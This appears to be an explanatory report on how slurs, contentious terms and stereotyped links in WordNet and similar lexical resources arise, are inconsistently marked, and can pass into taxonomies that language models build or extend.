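# Offensive and biased labels in WordNet and other lexical resources, and how they reach taxonomies built by language models

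## WordNet, taxonomies and the use of language models to build them

WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups words with the same meaning and links each meaning to broader and narrower ones, so that "maple" leads up to "tree" and "tree" to "plant". A group at Princeton University began building it in 1985, and it is now a standard resource for software that handles language. It also contains ethnic slurs, insults, outdated names for groups of people and categories that stereotype them, many without any warning. Researchers now use language models to build and extend systems of categories, and many of them train the model on WordNet, take candidate categories from it, or score the model's answers against it. A slur in WordNet can therefore become a category in a new system without anyone who worked on that system choosing it.

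### The parts of an entry

According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), the Princeton psychologists and linguists who built WordNet first wanted a tool for searching a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically, to be used with an ordinary online dictionary. The project grew as the group also sought to test theories of how people store words in memory on the whole common vocabulary, where earlier work had often stopped at fifty or a hundred examples. By 1993, WordNet held about 95,600 word forms and some 70,100 meanings. Version 3.0, released in 2006, has 117,659 meanings, according to *wnstats*, the statistics page of the WordNet manual. Of these, 82,115 belong to nouns, the part of WordNet that category systems use almost exclusively.

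WordNet represents each meaning as a synset, a set of words that share that meaning. "Board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee", and someone who knows English can tell the two meanings apart from the companion word. The words in a synset, in their dictionary form, are its lemmas. Princeton University's *README file for WordNet 1.7.1* describes them as "interchangeable in some context". The test is only whether swapping one for the other leaves a sentence true, so two words can pass it and still differ a great deal in tone.

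When the synonyms do not make clear which meaning is intended, a short definition, called a gloss, does. Miller and colleagues wrote glosses for readers who already knew English and needed only enough information to pick out the right sense, not to learn a new concept. WordNet therefore leaves out much of what people know about a word, which may include how rude it is. Some synsets do carry a usage tag, such as "slang" or "ethnic slur", but WordNet's lexicographers applied these tags inconsistently.

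Links between hypernyms (broader terms) and their hyponyms (narrower terms) arrange the synsets into a hierarchy. WordNet's makers counted x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation runs in only one direction. It is also transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, a maple is a plant. A hyponym inherits every feature of its hypernym and adds at least one of its own.

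DanNet, the Danish wordnet, displays the WordNet entry for "water pollution" with its gloss, "pollution of the water in rivers and lakes", and its number in version 3.0, 14518820. Its hypernym is "pollution". The copy of that entry in Sanat's *WordNet*, a Finnish dictionary site, defines pollution as an undesirable state of the natural environment, contaminated with harmful substances through human activity. Other hyponyms of "pollution" include "air pollution", "thermal pollution" and a synset with two lemmas, "noise pollution" and "sound pollution". "Pollution" itself has two hypernyms, "impurity" and "environmental condition". Both lead up through "state", "attribute" and "abstraction" to "entity", the single root of all nouns in WordNet.

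A hypernym link can pass on a judgement as well as a fact. That path includes the word "undesirable", and hyponyms inherit from their hypernyms, so anything that an editor or a program files under "pollution" is also classed as an undesirable state. This is uncontroversial for water pollution, but WordNet also has hypernyms for people, and these can pass on judgements in the same way.

### Why it spread, and who maintains it now

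WordNet's licence lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the database for any purpose, free of charge. The full text is on the *WordNet* (2025) page of the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences. The Initiative approved the licence in July 2025, long after most of the copying of the database had happened.

WordNet is also easy for a program to read. Each synset is a line of plain text with an eight-digit number, a code for the part of speech, the words, pointers to other synsets, and the gloss after a vertical bar. Fayed, Fahmy and colleagues (2026) print several such lines in *Automatic Part-of-Speech Tagging of Arabic-English Dictionary Senses through WordNet*. In a typical use of the database, they looked up the English translations from an Arabic–English dictionary in WordNet to work out each Arabic entry's part of speech, as a step towards linking the dictionary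 to WordNet. The eight-digit number is the record's position in the file, so it changes between versions of WordNet. Links that have to last can use a separate international index, where "water pollution" is i113300.

WordNet became the hub for wordnets in other languages through such links. ConceptNet's *water pollution* page, which draws in part on the Open Multilingual Wordnet collection, lists the French name "pollution de l'eau" and the Finnish name "veden saastuminen" for the same concept. *Cygnet* (2026), an experimental reworking of that collection, covers 47 languages. Chen, Lin and Klein (2020), in *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models*, took a sample of English WordNet and found that the Finnish wordnet matched 99.6% of its synsets and the Albanian one 3.6%. They also caution that the English hierarchy may not be the natural one in another language. A wordnet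 that copies the English links also copies the good and bad decisions in English WordNet about which concepts are kinds of others.

Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, and updates had become rare well before that. In *English WordNet 2019*, McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues count only one update after version 3.0 and attribute the slow pace to a rule that an expert lexicographer had to review and carry out every change. They responded by creating a fork, a copy developed separately from the original. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, can propose a change, and a small group of trusted developers decides which changes to accept. The fork is now the Open English Wordnet, which has its own free licence and whose developers invite corrections.

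The fork's first edition changed 2,002 synsets, 1.70% of the total, mostly to correct spelling, definitions and example sentences. The number of synsets stayed at 117,791. McCrae and colleagues wanted a replacement that existing programs could use without modification. Later editions went further, according to the release notes in Open English Wordnet's *Downloads*. The 2022 edition added links and terms from Taboo WordNet. The 2024 edition removed gendered language and added more gendered terms. The 2025 edition, dated 31 December 2025, moved proper nouns into a separate resource.

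How much these repairs help depends on which copy of WordNet people use. Much research on taxonomies still relies on a set of small WordNet hierarchies that Mohit Bansal and others published in 2014, five years before the fork. Corrections made since 2014 don't change that set unless somebody rebuilds it.

### Building a taxonomy and extending one

A taxonomy is a hierarchy of categories in which every link means "is a kind of". Shops use taxonomies to arrange products, search engines to interpret queries, and libraries and museums to describe what they hold. WordNet's noun hierarchy is a very large, general taxonomy. Experts have traditionally built taxonomies by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and new terms keep appearing. This has led to interest in automation, which takes two forms.

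Taxonomy construction means arranging a set of terms into a hierarchy from scratch. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT and RoBERTa, language models from the generation before today's chatbots. They took 761 pieces of WordNet, each with 10 to 50 terms, and used 533 for training, 114 for tuning and 114 for the final test. From each training piece they made sentences such as "A dog is a mammal", some true according to WordNet and some false. A piece with ten terms gives nine true sentences, one for each parent link, and 36 false ones from the remaining pairs. The model learned to score these sentences. For a new set of terms, it scored the possible pairs, and a standard algorithm picked the tree with the highest total.

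To mark the result, they compared every "is a" relation in the predicted tree, including the indirect ones, with those in WordNet. Precision P is the share of predicted relations that WordNet also has; recall R is the share of WordNet's relations that the model found. The final score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best version scored 66.7 out of 100 when the researchers gave the model definitions from the web, and 83.2 when they used WordNet's own glosses instead. The glosses evidently contain a lot of information about where WordNet's editors placed concepts.

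This kind of test counts a link as correct only if it matches WordNet. In one case the model put "horsefly" directly under "fly", where WordNet has "gadfly" in between. A horsefly is a fly, but the model still lost marks for the missing step. A model that left out a demeaning link would lose marks in the same way, because the score doesn't measure whether a link is fair.

Taxonomy expansion starts from a hierarchy that already exists, the seed taxonomy, and adds new terms to it. Mishra, Arjun and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rank, Chunk, and Expand*, define it formally. The seed is a pair (N, E), where N is the set of categories and E the set of parent-child links. Given a set C of new concepts, the program must find a set R of new links that attach them, and the outcome is

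(N ∪ C, E ∪ R)

Both halves of this expression are unions, so every category and link in the seed remains in the result, whatever the model does. An offensive label in the seed therefore stays in the expanded taxonomy unless someone removes it in a separate step, which the definition does not include.

For one of their tests, Mishra and colleagues used 114 small hierarchies from the 2014 set, removed a random fifth of the bottom-level terms, and had the program put them back. The terms to be placed, the candidate parents and the correct answers all came from WordNet.

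### Asking a language model for a parent

Suppose the seed taxonomy has "pollution" under "environment", and "air pollution", "soil pollution" and "water pollution" under "pollution". The new term is "marine pollution". Its best parent is "water pollution", since "pollution" would be correct but broader than necessary. There are two ways to get a language model to find this parent.

One method is free generation. The model is asked which category marine pollution belongs to and writes the most likely answer, which can be any phrase. That may well be "water pollution", but it could also be "ocean contamination" or "environmental problem", neither of which is in the seed taxonomy. In those cases, a person or another program has to match the answer to an existing category, create a new one or discard the answer.

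The alternative is to list the candidates in the prompt, here "environment", "pollution" and the three kinds of pollution, and have the model pick one instead of naming a category itself. Mishra and colleagues print a prompt of this sort for the term "Arctic Ocean". It gives each candidate's definition and path to the root, and its instructions include the line "Do not return any term which is not in the list". If nothing fits, the model should answer NOT FOUND. The full list for a taxonomy the size of WordNet would be impractically long for a prompt, so a system may first rank the candidates and show the model a few at a time, as Mishra and colleagues' method, LORex, does.

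The seed in this harmless example is a separate environmental taxonomy with its own definitions, not WordNet. WordNet's gloss of "water pollution" mentions only rivers and lakes. Read literally, it excludes the sea, so marine pollution would have to go one level up, under "pollution". A model given only the names would probably still put it under "water pollution", while one given the glosses might choose "pollution", which most people would call the worse answer. A category's name and its recorded meaning can differ, and which of them a model is given affects where it puts things.

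Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet may contain offensive words and that language models sometimes produce biased or inappropriate hypernyms. As a precaution, they let the model choose only among terms already in the seed taxonomy. This guards against labels that the model would otherwise invent or pick up from the web text it was trained on. It is less clear whether it keeps harmful labels already in the seed out of the new taxonomy, such as a slur that is itself a term or an insulting parent assigned to an ordinary word.

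## What makes a label harmful: slurs, sensitive categories, outdated names and stereotypes

A search for offensive words will find a slur in a seed taxonomy, but it can miss an ordinary word placed under an insulting parent, because both words may be inoffensive on their own and only the link between them is insulting. Labels can harm people in other ways too, and the repair depends on whether the harm comes from the word, the category, the link, or applying the label to someone.

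### Where the harm lies

An offensive label insults even when nobody misuses it. Slurs and obscenities are the clearest examples. Which words are offensive depends on time and place. In *Obscenity, slurs, and taboo*, Allan defines a taboo as a ban on some behaviour for a particular community at a particular time, in particular contexts. A word can therefore become offensive, or stop being so, while its database entry stays the same.

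A label for a sensitive category, such as religion or sexual orientation, can do harm when someone applies it wrongly or without need, although the label itself is not an insult. A staff directory that lists each employee's sexual orientation exposes people who had told nobody at work, even if every entry is correct and politely worded.

A contentious term is a word for people or cultures that experts advise writers to avoid, explain or replace. The harm is again in the word, but it usually comes more from the word's history than from open insult, and the category it names can be legitimate. For example, "Bombay" is the colonial name for Mumbai. *Words Matter*, a guide to sensitive vocabulary from the National Museum of World Cultures, a group of Dutch museums, recommends "Mumbai".

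A stereotyped placement is a harmful link between two words that may each be harmless. The museum guide notes that people still stereotype the Roma as thieves and vagabonds. Placing "Roma" under "thief" in a taxonomy would be slander, though both words are ordinary. Since hyponymy is transitive, the Sinti, a Roma group, would also be classified as thieves. Some WordNet hypernyms could lead to this kind of mistake. Choo and Bond, whose *Taboo Wordnet* adds offensive words and warnings to existing wordnets, point to the synset "unwelcome person". Almost all its hyponyms are insults, including "ingrate", "cad" and "sneak". If a program placed "asylum seeker" there, a list of offensive words would not catch the error.

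A correctly defined label can also cause harm when it is applied to the wrong person. "Thief", for example, is a serious accusation against somebody who has stolen nothing. Revising the vocabulary cannot prevent this harm, because it comes from how the label is applied. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, faced this problem when they collected judgements of the gender, skin colour and age of people in photographs. Some judgements were bound to be wrong, and mistakes could distress the people shown, so the researchers decided not to publish the judgements.

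A single label can involve several of these harms. *Report on research into bias types and patterns* (Masschelein, Truyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the Library of Congress subject heading "Illegal aliens", which librarians used for material on undocumented immigration. In 2016 the library decided to replace it with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", but the decision met political opposition. In 2021 the library replaced it with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" instead. The new headings drop the contentious word "aliens" and no longer apply "illegal" to people, but the second still labels a kind of migration as illegal.

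### Three working definitions

Yang and colleagues, Choo and Bond, and the museum experts each had to turn distinctions like these into rules, and the rules don't agree.

Yang and colleagues reviewed the categories for people in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures filed under WordNet's nouns and used to train programs to recognise what a photograph shows. Twelve graduate students marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Categories were offensive if they were inherently so, such as slurs and profanity, and sensitive if they could cause offence when applied inappropriately. The instructions listed "Russian", "Christian", "Republican" and "Woman" as examples of sensitive categories, along with words with negative connotations, such as "thief" and "underling", which the students were to judge by whether they would mind being called that themselves. The team wanted no mistakes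 in its list of safe categories, so it told the students to flag anything doubtful. It ultimately treated both offensive and sensitive categories as unsafe.

Choo and Bond wanted to help programs detect abuse online. They call a term offensive if the word itself has a negative connotation, and inappropriate if it may be fine in some contexts but not others. Their main source was a list of 1,688 Japanese words from cyberbullying researchers, and well over half of these were about sex. Many were neutral words, such as "urine" and "nipple", which are inappropriate at most, depending on the conversation.

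Each entry in the museum guide gives a word's history, explains who objects to it and why, and suggests alternatives, but the guide has no general definition of a contentious term. The museums' director writes in the foreword that readers shouldn't take it as a clear-cut list of good and bad words. Nevertheless, in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023) defined a term as contentious if the guide's experts had listed it. That gave them 75 English terms without relying on their own judgement. However, a word's absence from the list doesn't show that it is uncontentious, and the guide's makers call it incomplete. Europeana's *DE-BIAS Vocabulary*, a later list for digitised heritage collections across Europe, has nearly 250 terms in English.

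These rules can classify the same word differently. "Thief" is only sensitive in the ImageNet instructions, whereas Choo and Bond tag everything that WordNet files under "criminal" as disparaging. "Christian" is sensitive for ImageNet, but Choo and Bond's definitions don't cover it, because it is an ordinary word in conversation. The museum guide has an entry for the verb "discover", because the sentence "Columbus discovered America" leaves out the people who already lived there. The other two schemes would not flag that word. All three would flag an old term for indentured labourers from Asia, which the guide calls derogatory and WordNet tags as an ethnic slur.

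Most of this disagreement arises because the rules were written for different purposes. The ImageNet team wanted to decide whether a program should attach a label to a stranger's photograph, Choo and Bond whether a message might be abusive, and the museums how a curator should describe an object. Nobody compiled these lists to choose categories for a general taxonomy, so anyone who uses one that way is relying on judgments made for a different purpose.

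Even a single scheme can be hard to apply consistently. The ImageNet instructions classify "Woman" as sensitive because it sorts people by sex. "Great-niece" and "bridegroom" also sort people by sex, but both were labeled safe.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Yang and colleagues list "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" among the sensitive categories. Neither is an insult, and many people call themselves Zen Buddhists. The decision makes sense for photographs, because a picture of a child doesn't show whether the parents are alive. But a taxonomy of religions should include Zen Buddhists, and a child-welfare agency needs the word "orphan", so whether a label is sensitive depends on the task. Deleting every sensitive label from a general taxonomy would remove women, Russians and Christians, and leaving people out is also harmful. Masschelein and colleagues count silence in catalogue descriptions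 as a form of bias, and point out that readers can't find records that lack adequate terms. Yang and colleagues also caution that "safe" means only that the word is not offensive, and that inferring a safe label from a picture may still be impossible or unethical.

"Idiot" causes the opposite problem, because it is plainly an insult but dictionaries seldom mark it as one. Choo and Bond observe that usually only the definition shows that such a word is insulting, and that these words may matter even more than vulgar ones for work on cyberbullying. The museum guide has no entry for "idiot". It also isn't a slur, at least under the linguist Geoff Nunberg's definition, which Schaden and Gasparri (2025) take as representative in *Slurring without nouns*. Under that definition, a slur disparages people for a property that has historically attracted discrimination, such as race or religion. It mixes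 classification with contempt, and using it is a social transgression. "Idiot" condemns one person for something that person did or is like, and eCampusOntario's linguistics textbook chapter *Derogation, toxicity, and power imbalances* calls such words particularistic insults. As the name of a category of people, though, "idiot" insults everyone in it, so it counts as an offensive label however mild it sounds in conversation, and a filter made from a list of slurs would miss it.

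Some medical terms are acceptable in a clinic and insulting outside it. The museum guide accepts "dwarf" in a diagnosis, or in quotation marks in a historical text, and otherwise recommends wording such as "person of short stature". "Homosexual" began in the nineteenth century as a name for a supposedly abnormal kind of person, and the guide favors the words that communities use for themselves. An older clinical adjective for intellectual disability has become so offensive that linguists now discuss it among the slurs. The word's reference need not change in any of these cases. A medical vocabulary and a general taxonomy could give "dwarf" the same definition, but only the medical vocabulary would have a good reason to use it. A program that merged them would copy the word into the general taxonomy without the clinical setting that made it acceptable.

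Names of peoples are harder still to judge, because members of a group may disagree about them. An exonym is a name that outsiders give a group, and an endonym is the group's own name. Most exonyms, such as "German", are harmless, but some express outsiders' contempt or reflect their mistakes. The museum guide usually recommends the terms that people use for themselves and accept as respectful. This is sometimes simple. The Roma officially adopted that name in the 1970s, and the guide calls "Gypsy" derogatory when applied to them. The choice is less clear for "Berber", because many people still describe themselves that way while a growing number prefer "Amazigh".

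"Eskimo" shows why a database editor can't always swap one name for another. The term is more accepted in Alaska than in Canada or Greenland. It covers several peoples, including the Iñupiat, Inuit, Kalaallit and Yup'ik, and according to the guide, finding another name for all of them is not straightforward. Replacing it everywhere with "Inuit" would remove a name that many reject, but it would also misname the Yup'ik. It is probably better to split the category, which changes the structure of the taxonomy as well as its wording.

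Reclaimed words are former slurs that the people they targeted have adopted for themselves. Some are no longer slurs at all. eCampusOntario gives the example of "suffragette", which a British journalist coined in 1906 to belittle women campaigning for the vote, and which the campaigners then adopted. "Queer" is only partly reclaimed. Activists and academics began to reclaim it in the 1990s, and universities now teach Queer Studies, but some of the people it once targeted still don't accept it. Masschelein and colleagues add that reclaimed words are usually reserved for members of the group. Choo and Bond left reclaimed words for future work, asking only that an entry make clear when a word is partly reclaimed.

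A label from a program has no speaker whom readers could recognise as a member of the group, so it seems safest to treat it as an outsider's use, except where the word has become an established name, as in Queer Studies. Grammar also matters. Schaden and Gasparri contrast "Dante is queer" with "Dante is a queer". The adjective gives Dante a characteristic, while the noun puts him in a category and suggests that membership explains a good deal about him. The categories that taxonomies take from WordNet are nearly all nouns, so turning a description of people into a category can make it harsher without changing the word. Schaden and Gasparri argue only that nouns are more effective for putting someone down, not that slurs are offensive because they are nouns, since Italian has a slur for gay men that also works as an adjective.

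### Recording a word and applying it to someone

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "A sparrow landed on the wall" uses the word "sparrow", while "'Sparrow' has seven letters" mentions it. A dictionary that records a slur mentions it, which is reasonable because readers may need to learn that the word is an insult. But a system that labels someone's photograph with the same slur uses it.

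Schaden and Gasparri divide a slur's harmfulness into three properties. Its offensiveness is its capacity to convey contempt for a group wherever it appears, even inside quotation marks or after "not". Its derogatory potential is its capacity to put someone down in a suitable sentence. Its derogatory force is the insult it delivers in a given sentence. A dictionary entry leaves a slur's derogatory potential unrealised, but an output that amounts to "this person is a such-and-such" realises it.

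WordNet is both a dictionary and a hierarchy, so a single entry can both mention a slur and use it. Choo and Bond give the example of a synset of insulting names for Germans. Its gloss, "offensive term for a person of German descent", describes a word, but its link to the hypernym "German" makes the slur the name of a kind of German. The gloss and the link are inconsistent, because a term is not a kind of German. A program that copies only the names and links keeps the slur as a category but loses the gloss that marks it as offensive.

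Mentioning a slur can also cause harm. Stojnić and Lepore (2025) note in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* that scholarly works on slurs often open with a warning and an apology, although they only quote the words. Yang and colleagues printed synset numbers in place of offensive names. The Japanese researchers who supplied Choo and Bond with their word list could not publish it themselves, mainly because they didn't want their organisation associated with a dictionary of abuse. These precautions make sense only if seeing the word can hurt, whatever the purpose of the page. But coming across an insult in a dictionary is a different kind of harm from being its target, as the person in the photograph is.

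### Does the offence belong to the meaning?

Where a database should put its warning depends partly on what makes a slur offensive. Nunberg (2016) writes in *The Social Life of Slurs* that philosophers took little theoretical interest in this question before slurs became an issue in the American culture wars of the 1980s. The dispute since then has been about words, so it applies to offensive labels and some contentious terms, but not to sensitive categories or bad links.

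The most common view is that slurs offend because of what they mean. A well-known version is Christopher Hom's "The semantics of racial epithets" (2008), which Language Log's *Racial epithets, pragmatics, and semantics* recommended without endorsing. Hom holds that calling someone by a slur says that they deserve a negative moral judgement because they belong to the group it targets. *Meaning and Racial Slurs* also argues that the offence is more plausibly part of a word's content than something speakers imply.

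The best argument for the view is that the insult comes with the word. A slur and a neutral name can refer to the same people, but everyone who knows both words knows that one of them is an insult, and a friendly tone doesn't change that. Conventional meaning works this way. Lexicographers seem to take a similar view. *On Connotation, Denotation and All That* compares how five learners' dictionaries treat one racial slur, and all five include the word "offensive", some in the definition and some in a label beside it.

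Stojnić and Lepore argue that contempt is not part of a slur's meaning. They test this on "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter novels for wizards whose parents were not wizards. If contempt were part of the meaning, denying it should produce a contradiction, as in "two weeks, but not a fortnight". But "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods" is coherent, though offensive. Slurs also offend when they are negated or quoted. "Mary is not Italian" doesn't call anyone Italian, and "'Italian' has seven letters" is about the word, but a slur in place of "Italian" would be offensive in either sentence. They add that dictionaries define nearly every slur the same way, as a member of a particular group, with a note that the word is offensive, although slurs for the same group differ greatly in severity.

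Opponents of the meaning view explain in other ways why slurs offend. Prohibitionists hold that a slur offends because saying it breaks a social ban on the word. Another theory appeals to a word's tone, meaning the associations that history has given it. Stojnić and Lepore go further and attach the associations to a word's sound and spelling. Their main evidence is that unrelated words can offend because they resemble a slur. A common Mandarin word for "that" caused outrage in a classroom because it sounds like an English racial slur, even though the teacher had explained beforehand which word was coming. Some Chinese names for peoples were harmless when spoken and insulting only when written with a character containing the sign for "beast".

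Antony (2025) accepts their criticism of the meaning view but not their alternative. Antony argues that a sound offends because listeners recognise it as a particular word. This account more easily explains how a word can become a slur or stop being one, and why reclaimed words still offend when someone uses them as slurs.

The evidence from negation and quotation seems hard to reconcile with a theory that puts all of a slur's offence into its meaning. It is weaker evidence against the claim that slurs also express something bad about people, because insulting someone and shocking a listener don't always happen together. eCampusOntario gives the case of a police officer who lost his job in 2012, partly for calling a baseball player a "Monday". The word was a coded racial slur, so it disparaged the player while sounding innocent to anyone who didn't know the code. Explaining slurs may require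 both a theory of what they express and a theory of why they shock listeners.

Each view suggests a different design for a database. If contempt is part of the meaning, a slur needs its own synset, and the gloss should state the insult. A slur for Germans would then mean something like "German and contemptible for it", which is narrower than "German", so WordNet's hyponym link would be correct. But nobody deserves contempt for being German, so the category would have no members, and a program would always be wrong to put someone in it.

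If a slur means the same as the neutral name, the warning that it is offensive belongs outside the definition. Choo and Bond cite the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who would leave offensiveness out of the definition and record it only as metadata, in a usage tag. They plan to replace the hyponym link with "inter-register synonymy", a relation between words that refer to the same things but differ in tone. This would stop the database from presenting a slur as a kind of person. It would also make the usage tag essential, because a program that ignored the tag would treat the slur as an ordinary synonym and might choose it as the category's name.

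If a word offends because of its sound or spelling, even displaying it does some harm, and a system should show a number or a masked form unless the reader needs the original. Warnings would then go on individual spellings. But spelling alone is a poor guide for a program. The Japanese word "shakuhachi" means both a bamboo flute and, in slang, a sex act, and Nesterov and colleagues point out that "primitive" is contentious in "primitive society" but not in "primitive data type". A warning on the spelling would also flag the flute, while one on the whole synset would flag any polite synonym in it. A usage marker is most precise on one lemma in one synset, where the database records a particular word in a particular meaning.

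## How harmful labels entered WordNet and how they are marked

Most of the harmful labels in WordNet are there because English speakers use those words, and dictionaries are meant to record the words people use. Oxford Languages' *Sensitive Content*, the dictionary publisher's policy on offensive words, argues that dictionaries should include them because people who look them up may otherwise not realise that they are offensive. It also commits Oxford's editors to labelling these words correctly. A companion page, *Sensitivity Labelling*, extends the policy to the data that Oxford supplies to customers, who can use the labels to filter out what they don't want. Abdelzaher and Toth (2025) report that lexicographers generally do much the same, adding an offensive word with a warning label once it is frequent enough in a large collection of texts. WordNet's editors included such words but often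 omitted the warning.

### Why so many entries lack a warning

WordNet's makers wrote it for people, who can often tell from a word's gloss that it is an insult, even when no label marks it as one. But the psycholinguists they had in mind largely ignored the database. Computer scientists adopted it, and their programs often read only the names and links, not the glosses.

WordNet's age explains part of the problem. *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019) traced a set of insulting photo labels to WordNet. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that many terms people found acceptable when the project began in the 1980s are "totally inappropriate now". This explains outdated names of ethnic groups and disabilities well, but not slurs, most of which were already slurs in 1985. WordNet's editors clearly knew that, because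 they wrote glosses such as "offensive term for a person of Chinese descent".

Ideas about which words need a warning also change. Nunberg's *When Slang Becomes a Slur* discusses a sports team whose name is a word for American Indians. The team's lawyers argued that the name had never really been disparaging, and that dictionaries had begun to label it offensive only under political pressure. Nunberg gives the example of Merriam-Webster's *Third International* dictionary of 1961, whose editors warned readers about slurs for Black, Chinese and Jewish people, but not about "white trash" or two common insults for gay men. He explains that lexicographers are "creatures of their age". If Nunberg is right, the lack of a label in an old dictionary reflects what its editors noticed, and is little evidence of whether the word hurt anyone.

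In *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, the resource's developers McCrae, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that English WordNet, like many lexical resources, reflects some of the biases of the time when it was created. They also describe a tension between lexicographers' job of recording language as people use it and their potential to be "agents of change", since people treat dictionaries as authorities. They argue that a wordnet should reflect the biases in society without forcing more bias on the programs that use it. For instance, a program choosing a meaning for a word that refers to a woman shouldn't have only a male synset available.

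WordNet's editors were also adding about 1,500 synsets a month in early 1994, or roughly 50 a day, so they can't have had long to consider the tone of each word. The main source of new entries then was the vocabulary of New York University's COMLEX, another computer lexicon.

The free office program OpenOffice had a similar problem with its thesaurus, which its developers had based on a public-domain word list called Moby. In a bug report, Apache OpenOffice's *Remove offensive terms from the thesaurus*, a user asked the project to remove two racial slurs. The developer responsible removed them and then found "tons of racial slurs all through it", covering just about every nationality. Other users objected to the deletions. One said that a thesaurus containing insulting meanings had helped them avoid giving offence, and suggested using categories such as "slang" instead of deleting words.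 The user who filed the report had also asked for "black" to be removed as a synonym of "criminal". The developer defended that link because "black" has an old sense of "wicked" that has nothing to do with skin colour. The word does have that sense, but readers can't tell that it is the one intended when a thesaurus lists spellings without separating their meanings.

WordNet separates meanings, which avoids that confusion, but grouping words into synsets causes another because it makes them look interchangeable. If two words refer to the same people and one is an insult, an editor can put both in one synset, which hides the difference, or give the insult its own synset. Choo and Bond cite Isa Maks and Piek Vossen, who found that words with different connotations often shared a synset in the Dutch Wordnet. English WordNet generally puts such words in separate synsets.

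However, the English editors did not always do this. The gloss for the synset black.n.05 includes a warning that two outdated words for Black people are "archaic and pejorative today". Nesterov and colleagues noticed that another synset, colored.s.02, lists one of those words as a synonym of "colored" with no warning. A warning can also be too broad when words share a synset. "Queer" is in a synset with a much harsher word, under the gloss "offensive term for a homosexual man". The gloss fits the harsher word, but not "queer" as some people now use it for themselves.

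### Tags, glosses and parents

Nesterov and colleagues divide warnings into explicit and implicit markers. An explicit marker is a tag or property that a program can read directly. An implicit marker is a word in ordinary text, such as "offensive" in a gloss, which a program has to search for.

WordNet explicitly marks offensive entries with a pointer from one synset to another. WordNet's *WNINPUT* (2006), a page of the manual for version 3.0, gives the code ";u" for a link from an entry to a usage category and "-u" for the link back from the category to its members. The categories are themselves synsets, and bond-lab's *taboown*, the data page for the relabelled Taboo Wordnet, gives their version 3.0 numbers as 06717170 for disparagement, 06718862 for ethnic slurs and 07124340 for obscenity. A program could list every entry that WordNet's editors tagged as offensive by following the pointers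 back from those three synsets.

WordNet tags few words as offensive. Of the 29 usage categories in version 3.0, Choo and Bond found only three relevant to offensive language: disparagement, with 40 entries, ethnic slur, with 12, and obscenity, with 9. Some entries have two tags, and Choo and Bond count 50 tagged words in total. They compared these with a list of nearly 1,300 offensive words from the online dictionary Wordnik and found 18 matches. WordNet's coverage of colloquial English is thin, and some of the Wordnik words are missing from it altogether, so the unmatched words are not all untagged WordNet entries.

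Choo and Bond call the tagging "fairly hit and miss". A slur for Japanese people has the disparagement tag but not the ethnic slur tag. "Suit", for an office worker, and "tree-hugger" are both tagged as disparaging. One obscene word for the penis has the obscenity tag, while an equally obscene word for the female genitals does not, even though its gloss begins "obscene terms for". "Bugger all" has the obscenity tag, but its gloss is just "little or nothing at all".

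Some entries have only the usage pointer and others only the wording in the gloss, so a program needs to check both. The pointer also marks plural and comparative forms, so its presence alone isn't a warning. Glosses vary in their wording, so a search for "offensive" would miss "obscene", "disparaging" and "archaic", and might well return entries about military offensives.

Besides tags and warning words, WordNet's hierarchy provides a third kind of warning. A parent such as "unwelcome person" shows that the words under it are insults. This fits the design described by George Miller, one of WordNet's makers, who wrote in a 1995 introductory article that a word's semantic relations determine its definition. Choo and Bond used the hierarchy this way when they relabelled the database, tagging every hyponym of "unpleasant person", "bad person" and "criminal" as disparaging.

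That method finds personal insults quickly but roughly, since the name of a crime can be a plain statement of fact, as in a court record. It also misses many ethnic slurs, because English WordNet normally puts a slur under the neutral name for the same people, and that parent doesn't show that the word is offensive. For those entries, the program has to use the gloss or the tag.

### Contentious terms in four databases

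Choo and Bond's examples show that the marking is inconsistent, but not how much is missing. Nesterov and colleagues tried to measure this. To their 75 English terms from the museum guide they added 82 Dutch ones, and then inflected forms such as plurals, which gave them 154 English and 242 Dutch search words. They then looked for these in four databases:

- Princeton WordNet, version 3.1
- Open Dutch WordNet, its Dutch counterpart
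- Wikidata, a very large database of facts that volunteers edit
- the Getty Art & Architecture Thesaurus, a vocabulary that museums and other heritage institutions use to describe objects

In each database they searched both the names of entries and the text that describes them. Wikidata and the Getty thesaurus give each entry a preferred label, which users normally see, and alternative labels, which help people find it. In the two wordnets, the names are the lemmas.

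The search produced more than 203,000 matches in English and 47,000 in Dutch. These totals are a poor measure of harm, because many of the terms are ambiguous. "Black" and "white", for example, are usually colours. Even a match in the relevant sense can be hard to object to when it is part of a historical name. Of 9,665 matches for "colored" in English preferred labels on Wikidata, 8,552 came from archival records, contributed by the US National Archives, about soldiers of the American Civil War period in units such as the "1st US Colored Infantry".

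The researchers therefore needed a way to find the matches in which a term had the sense that the museum experts were worried about. They started from entries that people had already linked to the terms by hand. For each term, they collected the words in the text of those entries as background. They did the same for each new match, to get its context. They then replaced every word with a vector, a list of numbers that a language-processing program has learned from text, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Averaging the vectors gave one vector b for the background and another, c, for the context. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between the two:

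cos(b, c) = (b · c) / (‖b‖ ‖c‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. For "colored", an entry about a group of people should score higher than one about pencils. The researchers discarded entries that scored below 0.5 and kept at most the ten best for each term in each database. This left 2,307 entries, nearly half of them from Wikidata.

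To check the result, two of the researchers read a sample of 240 entries, 40 for each combination of database and language, drawn evenly from rare and common terms. The two agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged that 72% of the entries used the term in the contentious sense, which would be more than 1,600 entries across the whole set. A second check found that the method had recovered nearly all the hand-linked entries, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the background text came from those same entries.

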